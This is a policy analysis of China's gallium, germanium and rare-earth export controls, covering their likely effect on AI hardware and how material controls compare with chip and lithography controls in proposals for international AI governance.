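If the restriction removes 30% of supply, output falls by only about 0.3%. If it removes 90%, *m* is 0.1 and 0.1⁻⁹ is a billion. The sum in brackets is then about a million, and output falls to 0.215 of its normal level. That is a loss of about 78%, about 300 times the loss from the 30% cut.

| Share of input removed | Output lost if *s* = 0 | Output lost if *s* = 0.1 | Output lost if *s* = 0.5 |
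|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 9% |

The losses rise so abruptly at *s* = 0.1 because producers in this example can get at most 2.15 times the usual output from each gram, perhaps by cutting wafers thinner and wasting less. While more than half of the supply remains, these savings make up for most of the shortage. Well below half, producers have almost no room left to economise, and output falls roughly in proportion to the supply. A state would therefore achieve almost nothing by blocking a third of shipments, but could close most of an industry by blocking nine-tenths.

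All of this depends on substitution being very hard. At *s* = 0.5, even a 90% cut reduces output by less than 1%. The USGS estimates that a 10% rise in the price of gallium reduces its use by about 5%, an elasticity of −0.53. When an input is a tiny share of cost, the size of that elasticity should be close to the elasticity of substitution, which would put gallium nearer to 0.5 than to 0.1. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.31, and the USGS warns that its method may overstate how much users can adjust in the short run.

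The estimate is also an average over all uses of gallium, and some uses are much less flexible than others. In *China Has Banned US Exports of Key Minerals for Computer Chips* (2024), Valverde-Carbonell writes that several sectors have no substitute for gallium or germanium. In AI hardware, the case that a supply cut would do damage is much stronger for gallium arsenide lasers, which have no silicon equivalent, than for gallium nitride power converters, which have one. But data centres might be able to use copper cables or other kinds of laser for some links. A shortage reduces computing power only if nobody between the refinery and the data centre can work around it.

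### How much gallium China could remove

China could in principle come close to a total cut. The rest of the world had a supply of about 169 tonnes of gallium in 2022, by the USGS's reckoning, and all but 10 tonnes came from China. If nothing had replaced the Chinese exports, supply would have fallen by 94%. The USGS assumes instead that 15 tonnes would come from stocks and 77.5 tonnes from spare capacity outside China within a year, so the shortfall is much smaller:

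(159.3 − 15 − 77.5) ÷ 169.3 ≈ 39.5%

With *s* = 0.1, a shortfall of this size would reduce output by about 1%. But nearly half of the extra production would have to come from the idle plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, which the USGS assumes could restart after six months. If they couldn't restart within the year, the shortfall would be 61%, and the output loss in the example would rise to about 18%. The USGS's figure also seems to include 15 tonnes of capacity in Ukraine, which produced no gallium in 2022. Without that capacity as well, the shortfall would reach 70% and output would fall by more than a third.

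CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*, which mainly covers radar and other military electronics, gives reasons to doubt that other producers could respond quickly. Producers use a special resin to extract gallium from the liquid in which refineries dissolve bauxite, and the Chinese company Sunresin makes as much as 90% of the world's supply of this resin. In January 2025 China restricted exports of the extraction technology, and industry sources told CSIS that shipments of the best resin had stopped entirely. Other methods exist but cost more, so the controls do more to raise the cost of producing gallium than to prevent its production. The higher cost may deter investors, who worry about Chinese competition once the restrictions end. But gallium accounts for a small share of a laser's cost, so laser makers could afford expensive gallium in an emergency.

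CSIS also argues that American buyers can't rely on refiners in other countries. Japanese refiners, for example, get about 60% of their feedstock from China and the rest from scrap. CSIS thinks the American market is too small to justify risking that supply by breaking the December 2024 ban, so many refiners might stop selling to it even if China rarely checked.

Recycling offers little help in the short run. Valverde-Carbonell points out that it is complex and expensive. Much of the recycled gallium also comes from wafer-making waste, so the supply of scrap shrinks when wafer production falls.

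### The US Geological Survey's loss estimate

The most detailed estimate of what a cutoff would cost is the USGS's figure of $3.4 billion for gallium and germanium together. The USGS published it before the December 2024 ban, although people often cite it in discussions of that ban. The USGS modelled a broader cutoff, in which China stopped its net exports to every country for a year and American supply fell by the same proportion as everyone else's.

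To convert the shortage into dollars, the USGS used an input-output table, which records what 405 American industries buy from one another. It assigned all gallium use to one industry, semiconductors and related devices, and assumed that 7% of that industry's output needs gallium. Losing 39.5% of the gallium would stop the same proportion of that 7%, or about 2.8% of the industry's output. The USGS then calculated the pattern of production across the economy closest to the original, given the shortage and each industry's capacity. Finally, it deducted the higher cost of gallium, at about 2.6 times the original price, from gallium users' profits.

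The resulting loss for gallium alone is $3.1 billion, or 0.013% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The semiconductor industry bears 46.5% of it, and the rest is spread across many industries, including circuit-board assembly, vehicle electronics and computer manufacturing. Higher prices account for only 6.1% of the loss. That small share is consistent with the cost-share argument, but it partly reflects the assumption that output falls in proportion to the gallium supply, which is the *s* = 0 case in the production function. Germanium adds little because the rest of the world has more stocks and production of its own, and its supply falls by only 5.5%.

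| | Low-impact case | Baseline | High-impact case |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's net gallium exports (tonnes) | 96 | 159 | 214 |
| Stocks outside China (tonnes) | 24 | 15 | 3 |
| Spare capacity outside China (tonnes) | 114 | 77.5 | 41 |
| Share of US chip output that needs gallium | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Fall in gallium supply outside China | 33% | 39.5% | 76% |
| Price compared with before | 2.1 times | 2.6 times | 14.8 times |
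| Loss of US GDP from gallium | $1.7 billion | $3.1 billion | $8.2 billion |

The $8 billion loss that CSIS attributes to the study is for the high-impact case, in which spare capacity outside China runs out once China has withheld about 41% of its exports. The price then climbs steeply.

None of these figures measures computing power. The USGS counts LEDs and solar cells as part of the semiconductor industry, along with processors, and has no separate category for AI servers or optical links. It also assumed that devices containing gallium go to the same mix of customers as other chips. That probably explains why makers of photocopiers, toys and light bulbs have some of the largest percentage losses, although they have little to do with gallium lasers.

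The study also leaves out devices made abroad, a large omission for AI because Taiwan makes most advanced processors. If a gallium shortage stopped a foreign laser factory, the estimate would not include the loss, even if American data centres bought everything the factory made. The USGS also treats all forms of gallium as interchangeable, so the estimate would miss a shortage of high-purity metal or finished wafers. The study's data are from 2021 and 2022, before most of the recent boom in AI data centres.

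The loss of AI hardware could be proportionally smaller than the loss across the chip industry, because AI companies can outbid other buyers for scarce parts. It could also be much larger, for example if a missing $1,000 transceiver kept a $30,000 accelerator idle.

The estimate covers only the first year. Nedal Nassar, who led the study, said that new sources and substitutes often take far longer than a year to develop (Metal Tech News, 2024). The losses could therefore continue, but on the USGS's assumptions they would shrink. In the second year the idle plants would run for twelve months instead of six, so the shortfall would be about 27% even with all the stocks gone.

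## The case that the leverage weakens once it is used

Other analysts accept that a sudden cutoff can do damage, but think the effect fades and that each use weakens the next. A restriction raises the price of a material and shows buyers where they are exposed, so they have more reason to find another source or learn to do without. According to BRG's *When the Chips Are Down*, a consulting firm's analysis of semiconductor materials, the first restriction may shock the target, but the target learns from repeated ones what to stockpile, recycle, replace or buy from allies. On this view, a high market share overstates a country's power because it reflects what buyers choose while supply is cheap and reliable.

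### How buyers adjust, and how quickly

The first adjustment is usually to reroute trade. A ban on sales to one country doesn't reduce world supply, so traders can sell that country non-Chinese metal and send Chinese metal to the original buyers instead. Oil markets adjusted this way after the 1973 Arab embargo, as Gholz and Hughes note in *Market structure and economic sanctions* (2021). Rerouting takes weeks, about the time needed to find a seller and ship the cargo. It works badly if the restriction covers every country, or if the target was the producer's main customer, since few other buyers then have metal to swap.

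Stockpiles can cover a shortfall from the first day, but their owners may refuse to release them. In 2010 the Japanese rare-earth company Santoku held a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet factories, which it could have recycled into new magnets. Gholz and Hughes report that its customers instead asked it to increase the reserve to two years' supply. Such hoarding makes a shortage worse at first, because buyers try to purchase more than usual just as supply falls.

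Factories can cut waste of a restricted material within months, but engineers may need a year or more to redesign a component to use less of it and get customers to approve the change. By October 2012, some makers of high-end glass had replaced the cerium oxide in their polishing powder with other materials, such as zirconium, according to the French think tank Ifri (2012). Hitachi Metals had a motor magnet with less dysprosium by 2013, and in 2018 Toyota announced one that avoided some key rare earths.

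A factory can recycle its own scrap fairly quickly if it has the equipment, but the metal in finished products can be recycled only as they wear out. Many products also contain too little metal to be worth recovering. New mines and refineries take longest. Malaysia approved a rare-earth refinery for the Australian company Lynas in 2007, and the refinery began production in 2013.

A maker of AI hardware is therefore most exposed after its stockpiles run out and before a redesigned part or a new refinery is ready. That gap could easily last a year, which is a long time in an industry that releases new accelerators about once a year.

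### The 2010 rare-earth stoppage

The best-known test of these ideas is a dispute between China and Japan. China mined 98% of the world's rare earths in 2009, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). In July 2010, China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, which left a full-year quota of just over 30,000 tonnes, 40% less than in 2009. The quota applied to all countries, and Japan normally bought more than half of China's rare earth exports.

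On 7 September a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, by Wang, Cook and Teixeira, gives a timeline of what followed. Japan extended the captain's detention on 19 September, and two days later Japanese companies began reporting that their rare-earth shipments had stopped. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Chinese customs offices let some cargoes through a few days later, but delays continued until mid-November and also affected some shipments to the United States and Europe.

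China denied that there was an embargo, and some researchers have also doubted that there was one. Ifri pointed out at the time that exporters had nearly used up the quota, which could explain a shortfall even if China never ordered a halt to shipments to Japan. Monthly customs data show no obvious break, but they combine cheap and expensive elements, and a stoppage that began late in September could easily go unnoticed in a monthly total.

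A survey by Japan's economy ministry is better evidence. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, reports that 66 of 152 firms replied, and that all 31 that traded in rare earths had run into difficulties. About 45% of the 31 said officials had held their goods in the customs area, and 35% said customs had refused their export licences. Firms with problems may have been more likely to reply, but it is hard to attribute to chance that all 31 traders reported them. Traders also told reporters that even Chinese producers with plenty of quota left were not shipping.

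Prices rose tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium, and peaked in the second half of 2011. Since the quota was set in total tonnes, exporters had reason to fill it with the most valuable elements, which probably explains why cerium, one of the cheapest, rose most. The peak came more than half a year after the stoppage ended, so the stoppage itself can't explain it. By then China had also raised export tariffs and added new quotas, and frightened buyers were hoarding.

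Japan's government responded within weeks by offering about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies to cut reliance on China by a third. Of the 160 projects it supported, 65 were for using less or finding substitutes, 62 were for recycling, and only seven were for finding new suppliers. An industry committee reported in 2014 that Japanese demand for some rare earths had not recovered even after trade returned to normal.

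Alfaro and colleagues measured the adaptation through patents. They used a language model to identify inventions that used rare earths more efficiently or replaced them, and found a surge in these patents outside China after 2010. Industries that depended heavily on rare earths also increased their exports faster than other industries in the same country. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of annual export growth compared with the years before 2010. This is a comparison between industries, so it can't show that the restrictions left any country better off overall. In their model, other countries suffer considerable losses while technology stays fixed, but new technology later removes nearly all of those losses.

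Politics also helped end the shortage. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada took China to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012 and won in 2014, and China replaced its quotas with licences in 2015. Alfaro and colleagues attribute the later growth in supply mainly to China's relaxation of its restrictions, and less to new foreign producers. But prices had already been falling for more than three years when the quotas ended, so buyers' efforts to use less must have played some part.

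China supplied more than 90% of Japan's rare-earth imports before the dispute and about 60% by early 2018, according to Vekasi. She tested whether the stoppage, rather than prices and quotas, caused the drop. Controlling for both, she found that Japan's imports became more diversified after September 2010, but she found no such effect for American imports, which faced the same quotas. Her before-and-after measure would also pick up any other lasting change in Japan at that time, though a second test based on internet searches for rare earths gave a similar result. The 60% figure probably understates Japan's dependence on China, since many of the rare earths it bought from Vietnam came from Chinese mines.

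### Whether the stoppage worked

Gholz and Hughes chose this episode because it should have been close to ideal for the country imposing the sanction: a dominant producer faced a customer that seemed to have no other supplier. They conclude that Japan adjusted well enough to avoid serious harm, and that estimates of a sanction's cost are unreliable if they ignore the market's response. They had no evidence of China's internal decisions, and concede that it may never have fully committed to the embargo.

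UnHerd (2025), a British opinion magazine, describes the same episode as a Chinese success in which Japan backed down within four days of losing access to the metals. Wang and colleagues also think China was trying to free the captain rather than do lasting damage to Japanese industry. By that standard China succeeded, but it did not get its way over the islands, which Japan's government partly nationalised in 2012.

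Four days is too short for a shortage to stop many factories. If rare earths influenced Japan's decision, they did so through fear of what might come next. Their effect is also hard to separate from the rest of the pressure, because China had detained four Japanese citizens, cut off official exchanges and shut Japanese companies out of public projects. The episode is decent evidence that a threat to supply can help win a small, specific concession. It is much weaker evidence on whether a long embargo could hold back an industry, because China never imposed one.

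Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* observed in October 2012 that China had not stopped shipments when the dispute flared up again that year. The threat may have lost force, but the WTO case was also under way, and a second stoppage would have damaged China's defence.

### Why a threat may be worth more unused

If use speeds up diversification, a state has reason to save its leverage for something important. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give this idea a formal basis. In their model a dominant country, the hegemon, threatens to cut foreign firms off from its inputs unless they do something costly. A firm complies only if

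*V* − *T* ≥ *V*ᵒ

where *V* is its profit with access to the inputs, *T* is the cost of complying, and *V*ᵒ is its profit without access. The most the hegemon can demand is therefore *V* − *V*ᵒ. Suppose a laser maker would earn $50 million with Chinese gallium and $10 million without it. It would accept demands costing up to $40 million. If it then qualified a second supplier that could keep most of its production going, *V*ᵒ might rise to $35 million and the limit would fall to $15 million, even if it went on buying all its gallium from China.

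Firms in the model give in to the hegemon's demands, so it never carries out its threat. But their governments anticipate the demands and prepare by subsidising domestic alternatives or restricting the hegemon's products. In the simplest version, they expect the hegemon to take all the gains from trade, so they cut themselves off from it completely. The hegemon does better if it can commit to demanding less, because other countries then stay dependent on it. This complicates the advice to keep a threat unused, because even an unused threat weakens if buyers take it seriously enough to prepare for it.

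Clayton and colleagues also show that power rises steeply as a country nears total control of an input. Let *ω* be the share of a buyer's foreign supply that the hegemon controls, and *σ* the elasticity of substitution between supplies from different countries. Losing the hegemon's share multiplies the effective price of foreign supply by

(1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1/(*σ* − 1))

If *σ* is 2, the price rises 20-fold when the hegemon controls 95% of the market and 6.7-fold when it controls 85%, so losing ten percentage points removes about two-thirds of the increase. The formula assumes that the buyer is too small to affect world prices and has time to rearrange its purchases, so it understates the damage from a sudden cutoff that sends everyone to the same few producers. The economists applied it to finance and to broad categories of goods, not to single metals.

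These incentives favour restrictions that are brief, partial or slow. A two-month stoppage alarms buyers but does not justify building a refinery, which needs good prices for years. Slow licensing keeps customers anxious but supplied, and lets officials restrict one buyer's supply without giving others a reason to invest in other sources. China's recent practice partly fits this pattern. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) found that China's exports of rare-earth magnets were at a four-year high in the six months after its truce with Washington, but that it distributed them unevenly among its trading partners.

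A partial cut, though, does less damage than a near-total one, and far less if buyers can stretch what they still receive. The restrictions that best preserve China's market position are therefore the least likely to reduce anyone's computing power. They are more useful to a government that wants concessions than to one that wants to slow a rival's AI development.

### Why China's share has stayed high

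The record since 2010 is the best argument against the view that the leverage weakens once it is used. After fifteen years of warnings, China still makes 99% of primary gallium and does more than 90% of rare-earth refining. Its share of rare-earth mining fell from 98% to 69%. If *σ* is 2 and world shares approximate a buyer's own, that decline would cut the price increase from 50-fold to about threefold. But magnet makers need refined rare earths, and at the refining stage the increase would still be at least tenfold.

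Chinese producers can undercut new entrants once a restriction ends. Investors remember that the American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California after the price spike and soon went bankrupt. The mine did not restart until 2018, under MP Materials. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, reserves are the least concentrated stage of supply and refining is the most concentrated, and infers that governments could change this by building capacity. They could, but a lead in refining built on scale and experience may last longer than one built on ore, because each new plant has to compete with established refiners from the first day.

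Cheap exports may be a way of gaining power. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a hegemon may subsidise its producers so that foreigners come to depend on them. Some adaptation to shortages also increases dependence. Vekasi notes that a few Japanese manufacturers moved production to China, where rare earths were cheaper and easier to get. Japan's early progress in reducing its dependence on China has also partly reversed. *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* reports, citing a Japanese energy institute, that this dependence is back at around 70% because demand has grown faster than the new supply.

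A high market share doesn't prove that China's leverage is intact, as the laser maker with a second supplier shows. Buyers with stocks and a tested alternative may sensibly take cheap Chinese metal while supply is steady. The better measure is how they fare when supply stops again, and Japan offers the most useful test because it has prepared longest. If the restrictions China placed on Japan in 2026 cause smaller price rises and fewer lost orders than an unprepared country would suffer, the leverage has weakened, whatever China's market share. Shortages at Japanese factories would mean that fifteen years of subsidies had provided little protection.

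Gallium offers a second test, because high prices and a recent ban now give producers outside China a reason to expand. If they expand and stay in business after Chinese metal becomes freely available again, the 2010 pattern of entry and bankruptcy will not have repeated. If output outside China barely grows after several years of prices far above the Chinese level, a lack of warning to buyers can't explain the lack of new supply.

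## The case for controlling chips and machines instead of materials

Instead of restricting raw materials, a government that wants to limit AI computing power could restrict the machines that print chips or the finished accelerators. Researchers who design rules for restraining AI mostly recommend one or both. Their goal is for governments to know who can train a very powerful AI model and be able to stop them, rather than to win trade or territorial concessions. Controls on raw materials are poorly suited to this, although records of who buys the materials could help inspectors check what a chip factory reports.

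### What makes compute governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the standard argument for governing AI through compute. They compared compute with the other ingredients of an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) on four properties:

- Detectability is how easily outsiders can notice large-scale use. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling.
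- Excludability is how easily the holder can keep others from using something. A data centre can disconnect a customer, but nobody can take back a published algorithm.
- Quantifiability is how easily people can measure it. Inspectors can count chips, and each model has a known speed.
- Supply-chain concentration is how far a few suppliers dominate production, and how slowly new ones can enter.

Compute scored high on all four, and none of the other ingredients scored high on any.

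Compute is harder to find in practice than these scores suggest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The group identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it searched only for large sites it could confirm from public sources.

The table's ratings for raw materials and lithography machines are inferences made by applying the definitions of Sastry and colleagues, who did not rate either, to the supply data. Gallium is easy to weigh, so the ratings for materials reflect how well each property holds for the material's use in AI.

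| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Low: a year's supply for the world outside China would fit in fewer than ten lorries | Medium: officials can refuse a buyer, but other buyers can resell | Low: its weight says nothing about computing power | High: China makes 99% of primary metal |
| Rare earths | Low: they travel inside motors, drives and other parts | Medium: refiners can refuse a buyer, but finished parts are harder to stop | Low: most go into products unrelated to AI | High: China does over 90% of refining |
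| High-purity quartz | Low: crucibles go to wafer makers that supply the whole chip industry | Medium: a supplier could refuse a wafer maker, but not an AI developer | Low: use follows total silicon output, not AI chips | Probably high: no official share |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | High: they are the size of a bus, and few factories can house them | High: the maker installs and services each one | Medium: inspectors can count them, but they also print phone chips | High: ASML is the only maker |
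| Finished accelerators | High in large clusters, low for single chips in transit | High: sellers and cloud firms can refuse a user, though smugglers get some through | High: each has a known speed | High: TSMC makes almost all of them |

Of the four properties, the materials share only concentrated supply with chips and machines. Sastry and colleagues argue that, for chips, concentration also strengthens the other three. If nearly every accelerator comes from one company's factories, an inspector can register each one at the factory and track it to its buyer. Gallium can no longer be identified soon after it leaves the refinery, so having few refineries doesn't help anyone find it later.

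### Why concentration is not enough

Gallium is cheap to stockpile. A year of American imports of the metal costs about $15 million, the price of 500 accelerators at $30,000 each. A state that expected a cutoff could buy several years' supply for less than the price of a small cluster, although finished gallium arsenide wafers would cost more. States can stockpile accelerators too, but these cost far more and newer models soon outperform them.

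Gallium from one refinery is interchangeable with gallium of the same purity from another, and a metal cannot carry a unique identifier once it has been melted. An international chip registry would record the identifiers that chips can carry.

Cutting off a material also takes effect slowly. Wafer processing takes three months, and growing the crystal and packaging the chip add to that, so even a buyer with no stocks might not run short of accelerators for half a year. The chips already in data centres would keep running throughout. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the most capable models take months to train. A training run that alarmed another government could therefore easily finish before a gallium cut affected the data centre. If inspectors already monitored the building, its operator could switch off the power the same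 day.

Over several years, slower production would matter much more. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years. If so, nine-tenths of the compute that will exist at the end of that period has yet to be built. But a government that wanted to prevent this growth could close or limit the few factories involved, without depriving anyone else of gallium.

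Governments also cannot tell from a material alone whether it will go into a training cluster or a phone. American chip controls have used performance thresholds to cover data-centre accelerators and exempt gaming chips. That distinction is becoming less clear as gaming chips improve, but no similar threshold exists for a metal. China's licensing list, for example, includes lutetium, which is used in crystals for hospital PET scanners. Officials can ask what the buyer makes, as China's suspended October 2025 rules on advanced chips would have done, but they then depend on the buyer's answer. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls, but a general cut in gallium supplies would affect both.

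Nuclear controls are the usual precedent, and they too concentrate on the later stages of production. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, so gallium would correspond to a stage before uranium mining. Uranium is easier to police than gallium because it is radioactive and has few uses. Even so, the standard agreements under which international inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes exclude uranium mines and mills, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The main focus is enrichment, which determines how quickly a state could make enough material for a bomb.

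Controlling chips and machines is a more useful strategy for the United States and its allies than for China, because American and allied companies design and manufacture the leading accelerators and make the lithography machines. China has no comparable hold on any of these steps, so it has to choose between restricting materials, which is imprecise, and restricting chips or machines, which would have less effect.

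### What materials could still add

The best argument for monitoring materials is that it could help check what chip factories declare. Baker describes how inspectors might verify a treaty that required states to account for all their advanced AI chips. A state could cheat by under-reporting a known factory's output, hiding extra machines inside it, or building a secret factory. In all three cases, he suggests looking for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials, along with methods such as putting sensors on the machines, searching shipments leaving the factory, and checking satellite images. He presents this as a demonstration that verification could work, not as a policy recommendation, and doesn't work out how to account for the materials. Sastry and colleagues repeat the idea in a footnote.

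Purchase records have exposed a nuclear cover story before. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had bought suspicious material to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. Such records have rarely prompted an investigation, however. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War.

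Blank silicon wafers and the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography would probably be the most useful materials to count, because a fab needs more of them for every extra wafer it processes. Counting gallium would reveal almost nothing, since the processor contains none. Most of the materials that China restricts are therefore the wrong ones to count.

Even good accounts could miss a lot of compute. Suppose a large fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, and each wafer could yield 60 large AI processors. Accounts accurate to within 1% could miss 1,000 wafers a month, enough for 60,000 processors. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites might fail to spot a data centre with fewer than about 10,000 H100-class chips, so one month's missing processors could fill six sites of about that size. Those processors would still need memory and packaging, which is another reason to count finished parts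 as well as materials.

Controls on materials might also slow a fab that operates outside an agreement. Here materials have one advantage over machines, because a fab can run for years on machines it already owns but constantly needs new gases, wafers and coatings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the most explicit proposal, a "Compute Pause Button". An international body would keep a register of essential chipmaking goods, and companies would have to declare every transfer. The suggested list includes lithography machines, photomasks, tungsten hexafluoride gas and high-purity quartz parts for process chambers, but not gallium, germanium or indium phosphide.

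Proponents of controlling materials cite as a precedent the American law on "conflict minerals", under which companies trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold through documents and audits. The law shows that companies can follow a mineral through a long supply chain, but it is meant to establish where the mineral came from. Chip inspectors would need to know that none had gone missing, which is much harder.

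Al Ramiah and colleagues also come closest to proposing materials as a backup lever. Under their proposal, chipmakers that exceeded their production quotas could lose access to lithography tools, design software or rare earths. They mention rare earths only in passing and don't specify who would withhold them. In practice, China would have to do this, so the rare-earth penalty would work only if China agreed that the chipmaker had broken the rules.

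Secret fabs are probably not the main concern. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a fab is too large and complex. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes a similar view of secret supply chains, and suggests that regulations and whistleblower rewards or protection may be enough to detect them. If dangerous AI comes to need much less compute, it might become possible to hide smaller fabs, but hidden data centres would become a problem sooner. Withholding materials makes more sense against a country that openly leaves an agreement and keeps its fabs running. Even then, how soon this affected the fabs would depend on the country's stocks of materials.

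### What proposals for AI restraint ask for

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production, and two would control exports of chipmaking equipment. Their comparison has no category for raw materials, although the "Pause Button" is one of the eight.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for monitoring "key inputs to chip production", but the monitoring would start with fabrication and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. The draft leaves the details to an annex. Barnett and colleagues list restrictions on materials, such as silicon wafers, as one option for halting dangerous AI. By their ratings, closing a fab is easier than controlling the equipment and materials it buys. They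 rate such control as needing significant work before anyone could use it, whereas confirming that a fab has shut down needs no new technology because satellite images and electricity use would show it.

Materials figure even less in other proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of inspecting chips to confirm that nobody has sent them to undeclared data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting fabs and tracing the finances of AI projects, but warns that many purchases have other legitimate uses. Purchases of metals are even more likely to have such uses.

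Some proposals would use access to chips as a reward. Belfield would let a country import advanced chips only if it met international safety standards, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would similarly restrict access to the best hardware for countries outside an agreement. Access to gallium would be a much weaker incentive, because few countries make anything from it.

Controls on chips also have weaknesses. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or limiting chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that reliably measure their own use could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, and by then chipmaking may be less concentrated.

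Losing that concentration is one of Barnett's main worries in *The Closing Window* (August 2026). He argues that governments may later want to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. To preserve that option, he recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, so that fabs don't spread to countries unlikely to accept inspections. He also wants governments to track existing chips and steer smaller users towards renting compute. The concentrated inputs he names are high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines, and his plan doesn't rely on raw materials.

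Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. Even at the low end, developers could make up for losing half their compute in

ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years,

or about seven and a half months. This applies only to reaching a fixed level of ability, since rivals with more compute would also benefit from the better algorithms. It limits what any restriction on compute can achieve, but it hurts material restrictions more because they take longer to have any effect.

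Restricting materials could also make chips harder to govern. A country that feared losing many inputs at once might build as much of the chip supply chain as it could at home, including fabs, and Barnett considers this spread of chip production difficult to reverse. New gallium refineries in Europe or Australia would not make fabs harder to monitor. American chip controls also give China an incentive to build its own supply chain, and governments that use these controls as a bargaining tool may trade them away before they are needed for an agreement on AI.

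## Gallium and germanium: what the Chinese restrictions did

Chinese exporters have needed licences to sell gallium and germanium abroad since August 2023, so these metals are the longest test of China's current export controls. China now exports much less of both, and buyers elsewhere pay several times the Chinese price. It is far less clear that the restrictions have forced manufacturers to make fewer lasers, power converters or optical fibres.

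### From ore to data centre

To make alumina, a refinery dissolves bauxite in hot caustic soda, which also dissolves the gallium. Most of the aluminium then crystallises out, and the refinery reuses the liquid on the next batch of ore, so gallium builds up until there is enough to recover. The refinery runs the liquid through a resin that binds gallium, washes the gallium off, and deposits it as metal with an electric current.

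Germanium collects in the residues of zinc smelters and in the ash of certain coals. Refiners treat these with hydrochloric acid to make germanium tetrachloride, a liquid that boils below 90°C, and distil it to remove impurities. Adding water turns it into germanium dioxide, and heating the dioxide in hydrogen gives the metal. Makers of thermal-imaging lenses need the metal, but makers of optical fibre don't, because they burn the tetrachloride with a silicon compound to form their glass.

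Most of the germanium in an AI data centre is in its optical fibre. The fibre used for short links has a core about 50 micrometres wide, compared with about 8 for long-distance fibre. Its core has more than thirty times the cross-sectional area, so it needs far more germanium per metre. The transceivers at each end often contain silicon-germanium amplifiers too.

Gallium is present in even smaller amounts. Makers of gallium nitride power devices usually grow a layer a few micrometres thick on a silicon wafer, so a wafer 200 millimetres across carries less than a gram of gallium. The lasers for short links are cut from solid gallium arsenide wafers. A wafer 150 millimetres across and 0.675 millimetres thick weighs about 63 grams, of which about 31 are gallium. If each laser takes up a square a quarter of a millimetre wide, the wafer has room for about 280,000. Even if production wasted three-quarters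 of the gallium, a kilogram would yield over two million lasers, enough for more than 250,000 transceivers with eight lasers each.

No good figure exists for AI's share of demand for either metal. Schnebele attributes 73% of American gallium consumption to integrated circuits and 26% to optoelectronic devices, but the first category combines high-performance computers with radar and telecoms, and the second combines lasers with LEDs and solar cells. For germanium, Tolcin doesn't separate fibre in data centres from fibre in telephone networks. The calculation for lasers suggests that AI's share of gallium is very small. Its share of germanium could be larger, because AI data centres need so much fibre.

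At $2,400 a kilogram, the gallium in one of those transceivers would cost about a cent, so laser makers could easily outbid other users. But they buy finished wafers, often from companies that also supply phone and radar manufacturers and need gallium by the tonne. If a wafer maker ran out of gallium, it couldn't supply its AI customers, however much they offered.

### What happened to American consumption

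In *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study for India's Takshashila Institution, Kumar and Kotasthane (2026) asked whether the restrictions had hurt the United States. They counted a fall in American consumption as a success for China, unless buyers had switched to other suppliers or materials. They also counted higher prices as a success, unless those prices drew in new producers. They concluded that China had raised prices but failed to gain lasting leverage, because consumption had not fallen.

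The latest USGS figures, compiled by Schnebele and Tolcin, include estimates for 2025:

| United States | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 8,890 | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (kg, gross weight) | 306,000 | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Reported gallium consumption (kg) | 17,100 | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
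| Average price of imported gallium metal ($/kg) | 277 | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Germanium metal imports (kg) | 13,000 | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
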